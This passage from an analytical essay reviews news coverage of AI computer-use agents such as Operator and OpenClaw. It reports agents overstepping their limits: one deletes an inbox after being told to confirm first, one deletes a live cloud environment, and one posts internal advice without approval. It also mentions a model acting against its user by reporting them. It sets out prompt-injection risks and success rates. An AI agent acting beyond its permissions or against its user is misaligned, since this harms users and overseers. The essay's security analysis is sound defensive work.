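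In its July warning, VentureBeat also applied evidence about Anthropic's model to OpenAI's product. It cited no test in which ChatGPT agent had reported a user, and it did not consider how the safeguards it had just listed would affect the risk. ChatGPT agent was supposed to ask before sending an email, but this was a trained behavior, and a model acting against its user might not ask. Watch Mode offered better protection because it paused the agent when the user was away, whatever the model would otherwise do.

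VentureBeat was still right to raise the concern. Its best point was about false accusations. Anthropic similarly warned that the behaviour could misfire if Claude had incomplete or misleading information, and an agent that sees only a few emails and files will often lack context. But most users are much more likely to be harmed by an email sent to the wrong person than by a report to a regulator. None of VentureBeat's articles on OpenAI's agents gave the results of the 100-task test.

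### Developers' warnings and results from 2026

Anthropic warned about prompt injection when it first released computer use in October 2024. It said Claude might encounter malicious instructions in screenshots from internet-connected computers, and told beta users to take precautions. VentureBeat's launch article did not mention this risk.

Anthropic's warnings have become more specific now that Claude can work on a subscriber's own machine. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks for permission before using each application, but its actions can still affect applications the user hasn't approved. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, for example, the link may open in Chrome even if Claude doesn't have permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop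 the link from opening.

Anthropic tells users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government applications. It also strongly advises against using the feature to handle legal documents, contracts or medical information. That advice covers VentureBeat's 2024 examples of contract review and medical diagnosis.

Tests of 2026 models show low rates of successful injection, but these can't be compared directly with Operator's 23% because the tests differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results for three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks placed in material the agent processed, such as emails or web pages, had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94%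 against Luna.

The second set of results matters more for an agent that reads its user's email. A rate of 3.77% means that about one attack in 27 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would probably succeed at least once. As TechRepublic notes, these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack and whether another safeguard stops it.

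*Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says prompt injection becomes a more serious risk as agents grow more capable and more widely used. Anthropic's classifiers scan for injections automatically when developers use its official computer-use tool, but not when they build their own. The company calls these classifiers "one layer of defense, not a complete solution", and considers user confirmation before irreversible actions the most effective protection. A developer who uses GPT-5.4's custom policies to remove confirmations would give up that protection.

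Anthropic also recommends limiting what the agent can do, so that a successful attack causes less damage. Fortune reports that OpenAI similarly tells users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access and vague directions. Limited access helps even when the other safeguards fail, because an agent that can't open an email account can't send anything from it.

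## Whether companies can rely on agents

A person using an agent at home can watch it work and try again when it fails. A company has more to settle first, because many employees may run agents at once on systems that hold customers' data. Enterprise readiness has at least five parts that a company can check:

- Dependable results: the agent completes the company's own tasks correctly on repeated runs.
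- Security: an attacker can't easily take the agent over, and it can reach only what it needs.
- Oversight and records: someone can see what the agent is doing, stop it, and reconstruct its actions later.
- Cost: the savings exceed the price of the agent plus the time spent setting it up, supervising it and correcting it.
- Responsibility: a named person or organisation answers for its mistakes.

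VentureBeat's articles covered these parts unevenly.

| Article | Results | Security | Oversight and records | Cost | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Two benchmark scores, some known limits | Short list of safeguards | User can take over; agent asks before sensitive actions | Questions the $200 price | Nothing |
| Responses API, March 2025 | No measurements | Described as built in | Logs of the agent's steps | Token and search prices | Nothing |
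| Operator with o3, May 2025 | Benchmark scores | Injection test results | Confirmation rates, Watch Mode | Compares $200 with Google's price | Nothing |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Interviewees' impressions | Isolation, vetted add-ons, authentication | Monitoring, human approval | Effect on software pricing | Named owners, insurance |

### Operator's business testers

The Operator article that Kowatek reposted said that Instacart, DoorDash and Etsy were already testing the agent for uses from grocery delivery to personalised shopping. Brett Keller, chief executive of the travel site Priceline, praised it as useful for planning trips. The City of Stockton was exploring whether it could help residents deal with the city, and the city's director of information technology, Jamil Niazi, thought AI could make enrolling in services easier.

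All of these organisations run services that Operator's users would visit. Instacart wants to know whether an agent can place an Instacart order, but the answer would be of very little help to an insurer deciding whether its own staff could hand work to Operator. The article gave no test results. Retailers also had reasons to be wary. Loyola University Chicago describes a grocery chain executive who had invested heavily in online shopping and worried that browser agents would bypass it, which could weaken the brand and its promotions.

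In May, VentureBeat wrote that tests in travel planning and civic services had demonstrated Operator's potential for business. It cited no new results, and in January the city of Stockton had only been exploring the use of Operator for civic services.

The January article raised a better question, whether Operator was reliable enough to justify $200 a month. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, the subscription has to save five hours a month. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, instructing and checking the agent takes four, and the employee redoes every task the agent gets wrong. At a success rate of 58%, roughly Operator's WebArena score, the agent saves 1.8 minutes per task on average, and the subscription pays for itself after about 167 tasks a month. At 95%, the agent saves 5.5 minutes per task, and 55 tasks are enough.

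Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you*, also published at the launch, was more sceptical. It said that all of OpenAI's demonstrations involved tasks people could already do easily without AI, and that Operator saved little time once the user had supervised it and typed in passwords. In the example above, six minutes of supervision instead of four would eliminate the saving at the lower success rate. Axios compared using Operator with doing the job oneself, which a buyer should do before comparing its price with that of a free rival, as VentureBeat did. Axios also warned that IT teams might not be ready to secure agents that employees brought to work, a problem VentureBeat's article did not mention.

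### A "clear path" to automation

In March 2025, VentureBeat told IT leaders and mid-level managers that OpenAI's new tools offered a "clear path" to automating work without extensive custom development. The tools included web search, file search, computer use and the Agents SDK, an open-source kit for linking several agents.

Any developer could use the Responses API, but OpenAI offered its computer-use tool only as a research preview to selected developers in its higher usage tiers. VentureBeat reported this restriction and, a few paragraphs later, recommended the tool to managers for old applications that have no API, even though most readers couldn't use it yet.

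The article gave the tool's price as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. It did not estimate how many tokens a task would use, so a manager couldn't work out the cost of processing one invoice.

Nikunj Handa, a product manager at OpenAI, said developers could track the tasks an agent started, the data it gathered and how it produced its answers. A company needs such a log to investigate a mistake. But VentureBeat went too far in writing that the tools' security and observability would ensure compliance, because a log can reveal violations as well as help a company demonstrate compliance.

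The best defence of "clear path" is that OpenAI had removed some of the work. Developers had previously written their own code to manage a sequence of calls to the model, and the Responses API now did much of this for them. But much work remained. Soon afterwards, at VentureBeat's Transform conference in 2025, OpenAI's head of product for the API, Olivier Godement, said that building accurate and reliable single agents was "really hard" and that evaluation was probably the biggest bottleneck to mass adoption. He also said that the people who know a company's processes are in its operations teams, not its engineering teams.

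The unnamed journalist who hosted that session wrote in VentureBeat that the infrastructure for agents "is here" but that decision-makers would need operational discipline to make it reliable. This was better advice than the March article's. The journalist's examples of success came from Godement, who said that the payments company Stripe had reported resolving invoices 35% faster and that the file-storage company Box had automated the sorting of support tickets. The journalist gave no error rates for either, and neither example clearly involved an agent operating a screen.

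A later article by VentureBeat's founder, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found that the change took almost no effort. The survey covered AI systems of every kind, and replacing a model is a different job from building an agent. Still, if changing one component takes weeks, a company's first agent will probably need a good deal of custom development.

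### "Practical, reliable"

The May article's praise of Operator as a "practical, reliable tool" is harder to defend, because VentureBeat was recommending the o3 version for a job it couldn't yet do. That job was automating the browser steps in "complex pipelines", which are chains of software that run with little human involvement. A pipeline normally calls a model through an API, but the API still had the GPT-4o version of Operator's model. To use the o3 version, an employee had to type each request into OpenAI's website.

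The wording can be defended. The article had already warned that Operator was a research preview, and a research preview can still do some jobs well. VentureBeat's examples for data engineers were checking data and scraping it from websites, tasks where a second program can often catch an error before it does harm. Operator had also improved, so "more reliable" would have been accurate.

But the warnings were outside the section headed "Implications for enterprise technical decision-makers", which a busy manager is likely to read first. There, VentureBeat told data engineers they could delegate manual web work "with more confidence", but did not suggest that they first run Operator on a sample of their own tasks and count the errors.

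### OpenClaw and the people Franzen interviewed

Franzen wrote the article on OpenClaw. The press list on OpenClaw's website credits it to him and dates it 6 February 2026, so its first-person judgements are his.

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that gives a language model control of a user's computer. The user sends it requests through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can manage files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, so it can do a great deal without clicking on anything. It keeps running between requests, and according to Krebs on Security (2026), it can act without being asked.

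In VentureBeat, Franzen wrote that OpenClaw had "root-level permissions", which would mean complete control of the machine. He later wrote that such agents often run with "full user-level permissions", which would let them do whatever the employee can do. Either level is enough to read an employee's files, though the difference matters to an IT department. An employee of the networking company Cisco (2026) tried OpenClaw on a personal laptop and found that connecting it to Apple's Messages required giving the terminal full disk access, which the tester compared to handing over a master key.

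All four of Franzen's interviewees had a commercial interest in the subject:

- Tanmai Gopal runs PromptQL, a data engineering and consulting firm.
- Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, which certifies AI agents so that companies can insure against the damage they cause.
- Pukar Hamal runs SecurityPal, which handles security checks for companies buying AI.
- Brianne Kimmel runs Worklife Ventures, a venture capital firm.

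Franzen gave their jobs, so readers could judge their interests. But he didn't quote anyone responsible for technology at an ordinary company that had tried OpenClaw and then kept or dropped it. He also made part of Dattani's sales case in his own voice, writing that companies would probably be less willing to accept the costs of a misbehaving agent without a process like AIUC's certification.

### The five takeaways

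Franzen's first takeaway was that companies need less preparation than they had thought, because modern models can work with messy data. He wrote that OpenClaw had "shattered" the belief that they needed more, but his evidence was Gopal's opinion. Dattani agreed that the data was already there but added that safeguards and institutional trust were missing, which seems more important for a company deciding whether to use agents.

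Hamal said employees at "almost every organization" were installing OpenClaw on work machines without permission, and that companies were finding engineers who had given it access to their devices. Franzen warned that these agents could open back doors into corporate systems. He cited OpenClaw's 160,000 GitHub stars as evidence of wide use, but people can star a project without installing it, and neither he nor Hamal gave a count of companies. Kimmel said she tended to encourage the experiments because they kept teams sharp.

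Franzen argued that agents threaten software firms that charge per user, since one agent might do the work of many people. He cited a fall of more than $800 billion in the value of software companies. That fall may reflect investors' fears, but it doesn't show that agents were already replacing users.

The fourth takeaway was that companies would treat AI as a coworker and run teams of agents. Gopal said that senior engineers could no longer keep up with reviewing AI-written code and that people now maintained an agent to review it. He described one result as "glitchy" but working. Dattani advised companies to start small. The last takeaway included predictions that people would mostly talk to their agents aloud and that small companies could operate internationally from their first day. Hamal expected security concerns to slow adoption at large companies, leaving them exposed to smaller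 competitors with fewer scruples.

None of this established how often OpenClaw completes a task correctly. Gopal's remark about glitchy software came closest.

Six days later, Goldman (2026) gave Fortune's readers a much more cautious view in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. One of her two main sources, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had no product to sell. He explained OpenClaw chooses when to use its add-ons, called skills, and how to combine them, so a small error in its permissions can grow into a serious one. He advised average users to stay away for now. Her other main source, Ben Seri of the security company Zafran, expected large companies to adopt OpenClaw slowly.

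Franzen wrote that agents had reached the general workforce, while Goldman's sources thought OpenClaw was still for hobbyists. Both could be right, since employees can install a free program long before their employer approves it. Goldman's article explains better why the software is dangerous. Franzen's ends with instructions, so it is more useful to an IT manager whose staff have already installed OpenClaw.

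### The checklist

Franzen urged IT departments to adopt specific controls instead of blanket bans. He advised them to tie every agent to a named human owner or team, require authentication, scan for unauthorised installations, and make a human approve high-risk actions such as financial transfers. He also recommended testing OpenClaw only on separate hardware with no access to live company data, and allowing only vetted add-ons. He cited reports that nearly 20% of the skills in OpenClaw's public registry contained accidental vulnerabilities or malicious code.

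This advice is sound, and more specific than anything in the articles on OpenAI's products. Anthropic later recommended many of the same controls in *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by its deputy chief information security officer. The guide begins with four questions: what untrusted material an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can see its actions. Clinton also agrees that if companies simply refuse to allow agents, employees will adopt them in secret. The guide is partly an advertisement, since it pairs each recommended control with a feature of Claude Cowork. But Clinton admits that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet include Cowork's activity, so companies had to collect those records through a separate data feed.

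Clinton covers two matters missing from Franzen's checklist, an off switch and limits on the agent's tools. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete the contents of an inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. A model may not follow an instruction to ask first, so a policy requiring human approval needs software that enforces it. Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions, such as deletion, from the agent's list of tools.

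Companies also need a way to move agents out of the test system. Franzen advised keeping OpenClaw away from live data, but a company that wants agents to do real work must eventually give them access to it. Clinton's approach is to give an agent to a small group, monitor the records and widen access gradually.

Even a well-tested agent can behave differently when its model changes. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an agent that helped staff respond to technical incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, without altering its tools, permissions or instructions. The agent then found the cause of a problem and, because no human had arrived, asked a second agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can reach instead of relying on what the current model seems able to do. The incident is also a good reason to repeat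 the tests after every upgrade.

### Adoption and accidents in 2026

Companies went ahead with agents despite doubts about their reliability. Futurum's *Can Enterprise AI Agents Deliver Value Without Breaking Governance and Trust?* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026. In it, 72% of organisations were piloting or deploying agents, and 55% named reliability and hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as their top challenge. The 72% includes both small trials and company-wide systems.

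A VentureBeat survey of 101 enterprises found that 71% of enterprise agents were really chatbots and that 27% had no off switch, according to nocode.tech's *The Agent Governance Gap Nobody's Fixing*. With a sample that small, the 27% figure could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* found that two-thirds of enterprises let agents change live systems automatically, though only 5% fully trusted their evaluations. Companies whose agents shared login credentials also had more security incidents. Sharing credentials may cause the incidents, or companies with more agents may have more of both.

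An accident reported in March shows what Franzen's checklist could prevent. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, someone at Amazon Web Services gave an agent the wrong permissions, and it deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Keeping the agent off live systems would have prevented the outage, but the agent then couldn't have done any useful work on them.

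At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and for a time staff could see sensitive company and customer information. Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at the information. A rule requiring approval for financial transfers or file changes probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent only posted in a forum and an employee took the step that exposed the information.

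Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer of the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies will be responsible for their agents' actions, just as they are for their employees' actions. The named owner that Franzen describes helps a company find out what happened, and Dattani's insurance may cover some of the cost, but in Johnson's view the company is still responsible.

### Franzen's return to OpenClaw

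The February checklist is weak evidence that the coverage turned from features to governance, because much of the difference comes from the products. OpenAI decided what Operator could reach and ran it on its own servers, whereas whoever installed OpenClaw had to make those decisions. The format also differed, since an article built on interviews has more room for advice than a launch report. VentureBeat had already raised the security concern in a 30 January article, listed in *Tavily Pro · 2026 YTD* (2026), whose headline said OpenClaw proved that its readers' security model didn't work. A month after the checklist, VentureBeat covered GPT-5.4's computer use without discussing security.

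Franzen's next confirmed article on the subject is better evidence of a change, because it was a launch report that examined governance closely. In *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, published on 31 August, Franzen (2026) noted that enthusiasm for OpenClaw had cooled since March. The new version let several employees join the same agent session and recorded who had started a conversation and who had written each prompt. Employees with limited access had to ask an administrator for more. Franzen thought such unglamorous features might be among the most important for companies with hundreds of users. The article shows a sharper sense of what a business needs than the May 2025 article on Operator, but the byline on that earlier article is unconfirmed, so the improvement may not be Franzen's own.

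He then wrote that OpenClaw increasingly had the capabilities needed to deal with its security problems, "but not necessarily by default". He was right about the defaults, since TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off unless someone turned it on. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that OpenClaw's developers do not consider the new sharing controls a security boundary, so a company shouldn't rely on them to keep one group's confidential work from another.

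The Register covered the same release under the headline "OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire". According to ClawBeat's summary of that report (2026), the program's new store for passwords and keys was not encrypted on disk. Franzen's milder verdict is fair for a company whose security team will change the settings, but The Register's is closer to what an employee gets by installing OpenClaw without help and keeping the default settings.
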